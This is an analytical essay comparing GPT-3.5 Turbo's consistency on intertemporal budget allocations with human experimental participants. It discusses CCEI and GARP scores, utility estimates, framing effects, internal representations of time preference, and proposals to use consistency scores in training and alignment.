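People who did the same intertemporal task were almost as consistent as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they allocated their budgets very differently. As a group, they put nearly everything on whichever date paid more, while the model usually split its points between the two dates.

### The experiment with people

Chen and colleagues ran the human experiment in July 2023 on Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants. They recruited 347 people as a representative sample of the United States. Judging by the sample sizes in their regressions, 115 of them got the usual wording, 111 got price framing and 121 got the list of options. Only the first group can be compared directly with the model's main runs.

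Each person made 100 decisions, 25 in each domain, with the domains in random order. Participants received nearly the same instructions as the model, including the line "You must provide your answers in every round", which the researchers had written to stop a chatbot from refusing. The median participant finished in 30.5 minutes, or at most about 18 seconds per decision, so some human errors may come from haste or boredom.

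Only one participant in 30 received a bonus, and each bonus was based on one of 100 decisions, so any given time decision had a 1 in 3,000 chance of determining a bonus. About 12 people would have received one, perhaps three of them for a time decision.

It is also unclear how immediate "today" was. The opening instructions warned that bonus transfers could take about a week. Participants had made all their choices before they read that today's money would arrive immediately after the researchers confirmed the submission, and the later money after 30 days. While deciding, they had reason to think "today" might mean some time in the next week.

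### Consistency on the same budgets

The table compares people who got the usual wording with the model's main runs. The counts of people follow from the published predictive success figures.

| Domain | Mean CCEI, people | Mean CCEI, model | People with no GARP violation (of 115) | Runs with no GARP violation (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 70 (61%) | 95 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 91 (79%) | 89 |
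| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 60 (52%) | 81 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 50 (43%) | 92 |

The model's mean CCEI was significantly higher than people's in all four domains, but the gap was smallest on time. Pass rates on time were 79 against 89 percent, a difference that chance would produce about one time in 20 with samples of this size. On food, the model passed more than twice as often as people did.

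The 24 people who violated GARP on the time task must have had an average consistency score of about 0.93, compared with about 0.97 for the model's 11 failing runs. So people's contradictions were more common and more serious than the model's.

People probably did best on the time task because it has an easy rule. A month is a short wait, so someone who wants the most money can compare the two returns and put all 100 points on the higher one. Choices that follow this rule never violate GARP. Dividing money with a stranger, or choosing between meat and tomatoes, has no equally simple rule. The rule also makes mistakes large, because a person who misreads one round puts all 100 points on the wrong date.

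### All on one date, or some on each

Chen and colleagues fitted the same utility function to people and to the model, leaving out anyone with a CCEI below 0.95. They fitted it both to all the answers pooled and to each person or run separately.

| Estimate | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature, pooled (standard error) | 0.981 (0.004) | 0.466 (0.003) |
| Weight on today, pooled (standard error) | 0.513 (2.849) | 0.504 (0.003) |
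| Curvature, individual mean (standard deviation) | 0.825 (0.295) | 0.468 (0.072) |
| Weight on today, individual mean (standard deviation) | 0.547 (0.103) | 0.504 (0.020) |

The difference in curvature is large. The next table shows how many points each pooled function puts on today, calculated from these estimates.

| Return per point today / later | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 / 0.40 | 100 | 65 |
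| 0.60 / 0.60 | 94 | 51 |
| 0.60 / 0.65 | 20 | 49 |
| 0.60 / 0.70 | 1 | 47 |
| 0.40 / 0.80 | 0 | 36 |

As the later return rises from 0.60 to 0.70 dollars, almost all the points shift from today to the later date under the human function, compared with about 3 points under the model's function. The exact return at which people switch is uncertain because it depends on the weight on today, but the switch is abrupt because of the curvature, which is precisely estimated.

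On the time task, the rank correlation used to measure price response averaged −0.788 for people and −0.966 for the model, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the model responded more to prices. But a rank correlation measures how orderly a response is and ignores its size. People made more mistakes but responded far more strongly. In the fitted functions, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of money today reduces the ratio of dollars today to dollars later by about 2 percent for the model and about 41 percent for people.

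Spreading the points also reduces the total payout. At returns of 0.80 and 0.40, the proportional rule that approximates the model's answers yields 53.33 dollars today and 13.33 in a month, a total of 66.67, while putting everything on today yields 80. The loss can reach 17 percent, which is a lot to give up for receiving some of the money on each of two dates a month apart. Spreading does not violate GARP, since someone might want money on both dates.

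### Is the model more patient?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model's weight is similar to people's, citing pooled estimates of 0.513 for people and 0.504 for the model. But the human estimate has a standard error of 2.849, which is too large to support that conclusion. They acknowledge in their notes that, of the eight parameters they estimated across the four domains, this is the only one on which people and the model did not differ significantly. A standard error that large is impossible for a number that must lie between 0 and 1, so the approximation used to calculate it probably broke down, unless the figure is a misprint.

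When utility is nearly linear, the weight on today is hard to estimate because people tend to put the whole budget on one date, and these corner allocations only place the weight within a range. For example, a woman might value every dollar equally and have a fixed weight on today. In the two rounds closest to her switching point, she puts everything on today when the later return is 5 percent lower than today's, and everything on the later date when it is 15 percent higher. Any weight between 0.487 and 0.535 fits all her answers. With a one-month delay, that range covers annual discount rates from minus 46 percent to 435 percent.

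More rounds would help only if the two returns in each round were close together. If the experimenters drew the rates uniformly, the returns were within 10 percent of each other in only two or three of each person's 25 rounds. A chooser who splits the points gives more information because even a small change in the weight shifts the split in every round, which is why the model's weight has such a small standard error.

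The estimate can also depend on which interest rates the experimenter offers. Gerhardt and Suchy (2024), in *Estimating Preference Parameters from Strictly Concave Budget Restrictions*, give the example of someone who takes everything early at an interest rate of 0 percent and everything late at 10 percent. That person's discount factor lies between 0.91 and 1. If the experimenter had offered 0 and 15 percent instead, the range would have been 0.87 to 1, and the estimate would very likely have been different for the same preferences.

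To discourage corner allocations, which put the whole budget on one date, Gerhardt and Suchy curve the budget line so that each additional point moved to a date yields less there. Even someone who values every dollar equally then has a reason to split the budget between dates. In their time experiment, curved budgets reduced corner allocations by 87 percent. Giving such budgets to both people and a language model would make it much easier to compare how much weight each puts on today.

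The individual estimates offer better support for the claim about patience. The mean weight on today was 0.547 for people and 0.504 for the model, a significant difference. But 0.547 converts to a discount rate of about 860 percent a year, which is hard to believe of a typical person. A minority of very impatient people could have raised the mean. If nine people in ten had a weight of 0.513 and the tenth had 0.85, the mean would also be about 0.547. Medians would have helped to settle this, but Chen and colleagues do not report them.

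Doubt about the later payment could also raise people's weight on today. A participant on Prolific has to trust unfamiliar researchers to send money in a month, whereas a model is told to imagine a check, which gives no particular reason for doubt. People put more weight on today than the model did, but it is unknown how much of the difference was due to impatience.

### The San Diego students

Andreoni and Sprenger's experiment with 97 students is the natural reference for human time budgets, but its design was very different.

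| | Chen and colleagues | Andreoni and Sprenger |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 115 adults online | 97 students on one campus |
| Budgets per person | 25 | 45 |
| Sooner date | Today | Today, in 1 week or in 5 weeks |
| Wait for the later payment | 1 month | 5, 10 or 14 weeks |
| Later dollars per sooner dollar given up | 0.10 to 10 | 1 to 2 |
| Most one decision could pay | $100 | $25 |
| Who was paid for a decision | 1 person in 30 | Everyone |

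In San Diego, waiting never reduced the total payment, and in 33 of the 45 budgets it raised the total by no more than 25 percent. In that range, the choice is not obvious for a moderately impatient person. With uniformly drawn rates, only about three of the 25 Prolific rounds would fall in it. The Prolific budgets were better suited to testing consistency because they cross.

Andreoni and Sprenger estimated a discount rate of 30 percent a year, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. The 21 percent implied by the model's answers looks close, but it has a far wider margin of error and is extrapolated from a single month. Estimates for individual students also varied widely, with a median of 41 percent and the middle 90 percent ranging from minus 18 to 562 percent.

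The two human experiments agree most closely on curvature. Andreoni and Sprenger's main estimate was 0.920, which rose to 0.977 when they used a Tobit model, a statistical method that allows for corner allocations. Chen and colleagues also used a Tobit method and got 0.981 for their American adults. Despite their quite different designs, both experiments therefore found that people treat money at nearby dates as almost interchangeable. Allowing for corners also roughly doubled the standard error of the discount rate for Andreoni and Sprenger's students, from 9 to 17 percentage points in otherwise matching estimates, which also suggests that corner allocations reveal little about patience.

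The share of corner allocations varies widely between groups of people, from 23 to 88 percent in the studies that Gerhardt and Suchy compare. The lowest figure comes from an online study with payments of about $500. People may have more reason to want some money on each date when the sums are larger or when they are poorer. A model that spreads its points looks unusual next to the San Diego students, but less so next to some other groups.

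### People who split are less orderly

Of the 97 students, 36 never split a budget. The choices of the other 61 were much less orderly than the overall estimates suggest. Most sets of five budgets included two with the same interest rate, but with every token worth 25 percent more in one than in the other. In the poorer budget, where a token is worth $0.16 sooner or $0.20 later, a student might split 100 tokens evenly and get $8 sooner and $10 later. In the richer budget, where a token is worth $0.20 sooner or $0.25 later, the same student might put 30 tokens on the sooner date and 70 on the later one, and get $6 and $17.50. The student would then be taking less money at the sooner date despite having more to spend.

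GARP allows such a reversal, since the two budgets do not cross, but it is odd for someone who wants money at both dates. About half of the sets with at least one split contained a reversal. Undoing one required moving 24 of the 100 tokens on average, almost as many as the 27 expected from random choices. Andreoni and Sprenger put the average correction at only 1.67 tokens, but their calculation let errors in opposite directions cancel and included sets with no reversal.

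A chooser following the proportional rule would easily pass this test. Both budgets have the same ratio of returns, so the chooser would split them the same way, and the payments at both dates would rise by 25 percent. The model's clearest advantage may therefore be over people who, like the model, split their budgets. People who always choose the better date can match its consistency with a simpler rule.

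Even the 36 students who never split a budget gave inconsistent answers when the format changed. They also answered either/or questions that offered only the two ends of some of the same budgets. In 43 cases, a student chose one end when splitting was allowed and the other when it was not, and in 34 of these the student was more patient in the allocation task. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers also depended on the format, so disagreement between formats does not set the model apart from people.

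### Present bias and immediate money

Andreoni and Sprenger estimated β at 1.004 for their student participants, where 1 means no present bias. But the "today" payments reached the students' mailboxes some hours after the session, and the researchers suggest that this delay may have hidden a bias toward money received immediately.

Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020), in *How Soon Is Now?*, tested this possibility with convex time budgets in a laboratory in Kenya, paying participants through M-Pesa, a mobile payment system. One group received same-day payments immediately after the session, and the other at the close of the business day. Only the first group showed present bias, with estimates of β from 0.902 to 0.924. At those values, any delay takes 8 to 10 cents off the value of a dollar before ordinary discounting. This evidence is from average estimates; the share of individuals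 with a β below 1 did not differ significantly between the groups.

Participants on Prolific expected to wait up to a week for "today's" bonus, so they probably had little present bias if a delay of a few hours is enough to remove it. Both experiments used a single pair of dates, so neither the participants' answers nor the model's could reveal present bias. A fair comparison would need several sooner dates for both, and real money paid to the participants within minutes.

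### How much people and runs differ

Individual weights on today varied about five times as much among people as among the model's runs (standard deviations of 0.103 and 0.020). The difference was larger in other domains, including the weight on oneself in the social task (0.203 and 0.019) and the weight on meat (0.236 and 0.005).

Part of the human spread on the time task is measurement error, because corner allocations only loosely determine each person's weight. The variation among people is clearer in the other domains. In the social task, people's mean weight on themselves was 0.751, compared with 0.513 for the model. Individual weights varied widely, with some people keeping nearly everything and others sharing evenly, while the model's runs clustered near an equal weight.

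Randomly mixed sets of answers are a less reliable sign of variety in preferences. On the time task, 96.6 percent of the sets that combined answers from different people violated GARP, compared with 26.3 percent for the model. But even if nine out of ten human answers followed the rule of taking the better date, a set of 25 would have a 93 percent chance of including at least one that did not. Occasional mistakes by people with the same preferences could therefore produce much of the human figure.

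Across all domains and versions of the task, nonwhite participants averaged a CCEI 0.031 lower than white participants of the same sex, age group and education level. On the time task, their weight on today was 0.064 higher. These comparisons did not adjust for income, and all the measured characteristics, together with the domain and version, explained only about 4 percent of the variation in consistency. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to act as an African American or Asian person changed neither its CCEI nor its weight on today. A researcher who used the model in place of a survey sample would miss these differences and underestimate how much individuals vary within each group.

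### The average of 0.918

Chen and colleagues also compared the model's CCEIs with average CCEIs from 19 earlier studies of people, which ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 with a mean of 0.918. They found that the model scored significantly higher in every domain.

That mean combines studies that used laboratory budgets for risk or giving with studies that used household spending or supermarket purchases. The studies also differed in the number of choices and the range of prices, both of which affect the CCEI.

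Shopping data also seem to measure something different from experiments. In a 2025 supermarket study, Mingshi Chen and colleagues found that customers' shopping scores and experimental scores were uncorrelated, and that their purchases were more random than their experimental choices. Seasons, discounts and the time of day influenced customers' consistency in the store, while the model faced none of these. Scores on risk and time budgets are more closely related, with a rank correlation of 0.51 in data from an earlier laboratory experiment.

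On the time task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.079 above the average of the 19 studies, but Prolific participants given the same budgets scored 0.067 above it. The model's lead over these participants was therefore 0.012, about 85 percent smaller than its lead over the 19-study average. The smaller figure is a better estimate of its advantage because the participants did the same task. It applies only to the usual wording, since people were more consistent than the model with price framing and with the list.

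## What a high consistency score shows about a model

On time budgets, GPT-3.5 Turbo's mean CCEI was 0.997. Getting from that number to a claim about what the model prefers, or whether people should let it handle their money, takes an argument with several steps:

1. The model's allocations satisfy GARP, or come very close.
2. So some utility function fits them.
3. So the model acts as if it were maximizing that function.
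4. So the model has stable preferences, or people can trust it to decide for them.

The second step follows from the first by Afriat's theorem. Andrews points out that if a model passes, no further test of the same data can show it to be irrational in this sense. But new data can, and the third step is partly about new data.

In its modest form, the third step only redescribes the choices. Chen and colleagues (2023) define economic rationality as consistency with utility maximization, which is a claim about the pattern in a set of answers. Their results support this claim for the usual wording of the task, but it could be true of a model that had no wants.

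"Acts as if" can also be a prediction about how the model will choose from budgets it has not yet seen, but GARP alone is little help in predicting those choices. The consistent chooser in the earlier example took 56 dollars today and 12 in a month when a point returned 0.80 dollars today or 0.40 in a month. If the two rates swap, this person can put any number of the 100 points on today and still pass, because the first bundle would now require 155 points. More rounds narrow the range, but a precise prediction still depends on the utility formula the economist assumes.

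Some philosophers object that revealed preference theories don't say what causes a choice. *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2019) argues that they don't have to, because a theory can also explain facts by bringing many of them under one pattern. By that standard, the function fitted to GPT-3.5 Turbo explains the model's choices well within a single wording of the task, since two numbers summarize more than 2,200 time allocations. With price framing, the choices were too erratic for Chen and colleagues to fit any function.

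### Five rules with a perfect score

A chooser can satisfy GARP by following a simple rule. Each rule in the table has a CCEI of exactly 1, because each one maximizes some utility function. The last two columns add up the dollars from both dates.

| Rule | What it maximizes | Price response | Total at 0.80 today / 0.20 later | Total at 0.20 today / 0.80 later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything today | Money today | about −1 | $80 | $20 |
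| Even split of points | The product of the two payments | −1 | $50 | $50 |
| Everything on the better rate | Total money | about −1 | $80 | $80 |
| Proportional rule | The sum of the payments' square roots | −1 | $68 | $68 |
| Equal dollars at both dates | The smaller payment | none | $32 | $32 |

Price response rules out only the last of these rules, because it is calculated from dollars instead of points. Even a chooser who always splits the points the same way scores −1. The equal-dollar chooser moves just enough points to the date when each point is worth less to keep the ratio of dollars constant, so there is no correlation to calculate.

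The rules are easier to tell apart by how strongly the split of points responds to the two returns. The exponent ρ/(1 − ρ) in the earlier formula for the split measures this. It is 0 for an even split, 1 for the proportional rule and −1 for equal dollars, and it grows without limit as the chooser gets closer to putting every point on the higher return. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ρ was 0.466, so the exponent was about 0.87.

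### What the proportional rule costs

Consistency is also different from making the most money. At returns of 0.80 and 0.20, the proportional rule's 64 dollars today and 4 in a month fall 15 percent short of the 80 dollars available today. If r is the lower return divided by the higher one, the share it gives up is

$$1 - \frac{1+r^2}{1+r} = \frac{r(1-r)}{1+r}$$

This is zero when the returns are equal and approaches zero when one of them is negligible. It peaks at about 17 percent when r is √2 − 1, or roughly 0.41, as with returns of 0.80 and 0.33.

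A person who wants money on both dates can save some of today's cash instead of accepting the loss. Taking all 80 dollars today and saving 4 leaves 76 dollars now and 4 in a month, which is better than 64 and 4 for anyone who likes money. (With the rates reversed, the person would need a loan to do the same.) The test can't detect this mistake because it covers only the budgets as stated, without outside saving or borrowing. An adviser who divided a client's money this way would score 1 even though the client lost 12 dollars.

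### Is a consistent rule enough?

Economic theory has only ever required people to follow a consistent rule, which gives economists a good reply to the complaint about simple rules. Most participants in the human experiment seem to have compared the two returns and taken the better one, and nobody concludes that they have no preferences. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), which treats AI systems as agents that respond to incentives, makes this comparison with people explicitly, pointing out that economists study human incentives without knowing how the brain produces each choice. It adds that, in the revealed preference tradition, what economists attribute to an agent is "nothing more than a compact account of stable choices".

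This reply successfully defends the third step. If using the proportional rule disqualified a language model, taking the better date would have to disqualify the people too. The fourth step needs more support, because 25 answers to one form of a question are weak evidence that choices are stable. A person who prefers money sooner should still prefer it the next day, and when someone else asks the question in different words.

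### Does the preference survive rewording?

Economists call this requirement invariance, meaning that a choice should depend on what the options are and not on how they are described. People often violate it. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) includes a classic pair of questions from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the first, a person receives 1,000 and then chooses between a sure 500 more and a 50 percent chance of 1,000 more. In the second, the person receives 2,000 and then chooses between a sure loss of 500 and a 50 percent chance of losing 1,000. Both questions offer the same final amounts, either 1,500 for sure or even odds of 1,000 and 2,000, but most people take the sure amount in the first and the gamble in the second.

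A CCEI calculated from a single wording can't reveal this kind of failure. A model that always applies the proportional rule to the displayed numbers scores 1 with either wording, but combining one round from each can lower the score to 0.79, as in the earlier example of occasional conversion. Researchers could therefore test invariance with existing tools by mixing both wordings in one run and scoring all the rounds together.

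Buchanan and Foster measured invariance using menus of investments. When one investment had both a higher expected return and less risk, all twelve models were more likely to choose it. The share of consistent rankings among three investments was 1 for four models and lowest for Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 0.857.

Features that should not matter had more influence. Offered the same investment twice under the labels A and B, a chooser without a bias should pick each label half the time, but most of the models nearly always picked the same one. Buchanan and Foster note that this costs nothing, since both labels lead to the same investment. When they added a plainly worse third investment, they measured how far the odds between the original two moved:

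$$I = \frac{2}{1 + e^{|D|}}$$

Here D is the change in the log odds, and an index of 1 means no change. The models' average index ranged from 0.92 for a small Llama model to 0.12 for Google's Gemma 4. In a single comparison, an index of 0.12 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15, enough to turn an even choice into a 94 percent preference. The CCEI uses only the choices made, so it does not detect such a shift unless the shift changes a choice.

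### Stability from calculating expected value

More recent models are much less sensitive to wording, at least in simple gambles. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The sure amount at which a model switches between the two options is its certainty equivalent. The researchers then varied the order of the options, the answer format and the phrasing, using 37 rewrites that kept the information the same and 31 that added an irrelevant sentence.

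Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as risk neutral on a scale with whole-token steps. Sensitivity to the way they asked fell over the same generations. For GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, the changes made almost no difference. Claude Opus 5 was the exception. Its certainty equivalent moved by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 more stable than the others, but the figures it cites measure spread, so a higher number means less stability.)

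Mikaelson and colleagues write in their abstract that newer models are more stable because they more often choose by calculating expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability, but their discussion treats this as a hypothesis. Calculation would make choices more stable because it gives the same answer however the question is asked, while an impression may change. Older models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the options at once or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. Results in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) also fit this account. GPT-4o mini took gambles worth less than the sure option 54 percent of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 3 percent of the time.

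Expected value can't fully explain these results, however. Mikaelson and colleagues also wrote realistic scenarios in which a bad outcome triggers a stated disaster, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. Models that were cautious in these cases stayed equally cautious under every rewording. Their answers varied much more when a bad outcome meant only less of something, such as less revenue or fewer trips. The researchers tentatively suggest that a model is stable when the scenario lets it settle on one rule, whichever rule that is. Similarly, the table of rules shows that a chooser who sticks to any one of the five is perfectly consistent under GARP.

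The trend toward calculation also seems to be recent. Bini and colleagues found that models of the GPT-4 era were moving the other way, toward human-like answers. On six questions that reveal biases in people's preferences, Claude 2 gave a human-like answer to one, and the later Claude 3 Opus did so on four. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback was partly responsible. The two studies used different questions, so differences in the tasks as well as the models may explain the reversal.

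If a current model treated time budgets as arithmetic, it would put the whole budget on the option with the better rate, score 1 and have a curvature near 1, like the people in the 2023 study and unlike GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is a guess until someone runs the task. A model that calculates reliably in one setting may also not do so in another. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the expected value of a dollar gamble from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 went from being risk neutral to giving up about 8 percent of the expected value for certainty, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from giving up 10 percent to 24 percent. A utility function can allow for more caution at higher stakes, so this change need not lower a consistency score. But a function fitted to small sums, like those in the time task, can mispredict choices about large ones.

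### Evidence from inside models

Choices alone can't show whether a model has anything that works like a preference or just applies a rule to the numbers in the prompt. Economists who study people mostly have to rely on choices. But if a language model's developer has released its weights, researchers can inspect the values it computes internally, change them, and see whether the choice changes.

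*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model from Alibaba, affect its choice between a short-term and a long-term option. One method, activation patching, copies internal values from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another to test whether they change the choice. Four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35. A simple classifier applied to layer 26 identified which option the model leaned toward with 99.2 percent accuracy.

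The researchers also tried to push the preference in a chosen direction by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal values, a technique called steering. At layer 22, this made a long-term answer about 3.4 times as likely relative to a short-term one. The effect was weaker at layer 26, where the preference was easiest to read, so the layer that shows a preference most clearly is not necessarily the one that most influences the answer. The researchers describe the steering evidence as suggestive.

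So this model contains something that represents time and influences its choices. It is less clear whether that amounts to a preference, because the model could not use it sensibly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered it $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and in some prompts set a deadline of between one and five years. Only the six-month payment could meet the deadline, yet the model chose the ten-year payment in about half of these cases, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Without a deadline, its choices had been stable when the order changed. The strongest of the 29 other models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the payment that could meet the deadline in at least 95 percent of cases.

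Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, found a link between risk and time preferences, which Chen and colleagues had measured separately. They identified a direction in the models' internal values that ordered the models' choices between lotteries, and steered along it. Steering a model toward risk seeking lowered its implied discount rate, and steering it toward risk aversion raised it. People tend to show the opposite pattern, with greater risk aversion going with more patience, though the models' pattern makes some sense because a payment in a month is less certain than one today. Steering had only a weak effect on how the models shared money.

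If patience and risk attitude depend on the same internal direction, high scores on the time and risk tasks are not independent evidence of two separate preferences. An instruction or training method that makes a model bolder with investments might also make it more willing to wait. Neither study used budget allocations, so it is unknown whether the same internal features are active when a model divides 100 points.

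### Whose preferences?

Even if a model did have stable preferences about money and time, a person handing over a savings decision would still need to know whether those preferences were good and whether they resembled the person's own. Andrews emphasizes that coherence is not enough for good behavior, because a model could satisfy every axiom while pursuing a terrible objective. A mild example is a model that always chooses the later payment, even at a quarter of the return.

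Training can also give a model a chosen preference. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B toward two target levels of risk aversion, one close to risk neutral and one more cautious, and each version's choices closely matched its target. The two versions would give a client different portfolios, and a consistency score doesn't show which one the client would want.

A good delegate also adjusts to the person it works for. In the token gambles, Claude Opus 5 had a certainty equivalent of 9.10 when choosing for itself and 7.98 when choosing for a human, so its choices were more cautious with someone else's tokens. GPT-5.6 had a certainty equivalent of 9.50 in both cases. GPT-5.6 was more consistent across beneficiaries, but most people dislike risk, and a cautious client might be better off with Claude Opus 5.

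Gans and Holden (2026) ask the larger question in the title of their November working paper, *Are Revealed Preferences All You Need for AI Alignment?* The answer depends partly on whose choices reveal the preferences. The CCEI is calculated only from the model's choices. Other researchers apply revealed preference theory to the person giving the instructions, which is more useful for delegation. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared an AI agent given a person's 13 earlier choices with one given the person's written instructions. The agent with the choices did better, largely because people found it hard to put their preferences into words.

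Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, uses both sets of choices. He models an AI's behavior as a mixture of two rules, one based on the person's preferences and the other on the AI's own, and proves that an observer can generally infer from choice data how similar the two are. Under his assumptions, the observer can do this even after seeing only the AI's choices. Similarity to the person is what a client cares about, and the CCEI doesn't measure it. An agent that follows the client faithfully and one that ignores the client can both score 1.

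### Training on the score

Andrews proposes using the CCEI to train models as well as to evaluate them. The trainer gives the model a role and a series of budgets with varying prices and income, then penalizes it by 1 − CCEI. No human has to label the right answers, because the CCEI is calculated from the model's own choices. He suggests repeating this in many contexts, such as groceries, retirement savings and working time, while requiring consistency only within one role at a time. He intends the penalty to supplement other training signals.

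All five rules in the table have a penalty of zero, and a model could learn the even split more easily than a sensible plan for someone's retirement. The index can also miss improvement, because it depends on the worst contradiction in a run, and fixing all the others would leave the penalty unchanged. Andrews considers indices based on money pumps as an alternative, but they can jump when a choice changes only slightly, which makes them awkward for training.

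Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, also object that a penalty may interfere with the training algorithm in unexpected ways and that someone has to decide how heavily to weight it. They cite evidence that the CCEI is very sensitive to the design of the test. Instead of using a penalty, they put consistency into the training data. They generated 50,000 artificial consumers, each with 50 choices among three goods, by drawing random bundles and keeping only those that did not violate GARP. They then fine-tuned Chronos-2, an Amazon model for forecasting series of numbers, on these histories.

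Chronos-2 was tested on predicting the choices of 154 real people in an investment experiment, given each person's first 35 decisions. Training it on consistent consumers reduced the prediction error by 31 percent for the next choice and by 17 to 18 percent over longer stretches, even though only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP. Assuming consistency therefore helped predict the choices of people who are only roughly consistent. But Chronos-2 is not a language model and was forecasting other people's decisions, so the result doesn't show that a penalty for inconsistency would improve a chatbot's own choices.

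Training on the score would also change what a high score means. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.997 was informative partly because, as far as anyone knows, OpenAI had not trained it for this test. For a model trained on 1 − CCEI, a score near 1 on similar budgets would mainly confirm that the training had worked. Evaluators would have to keep some wordings, answer formats and kinds of goods out of training, and check whether the model was still consistent on those.
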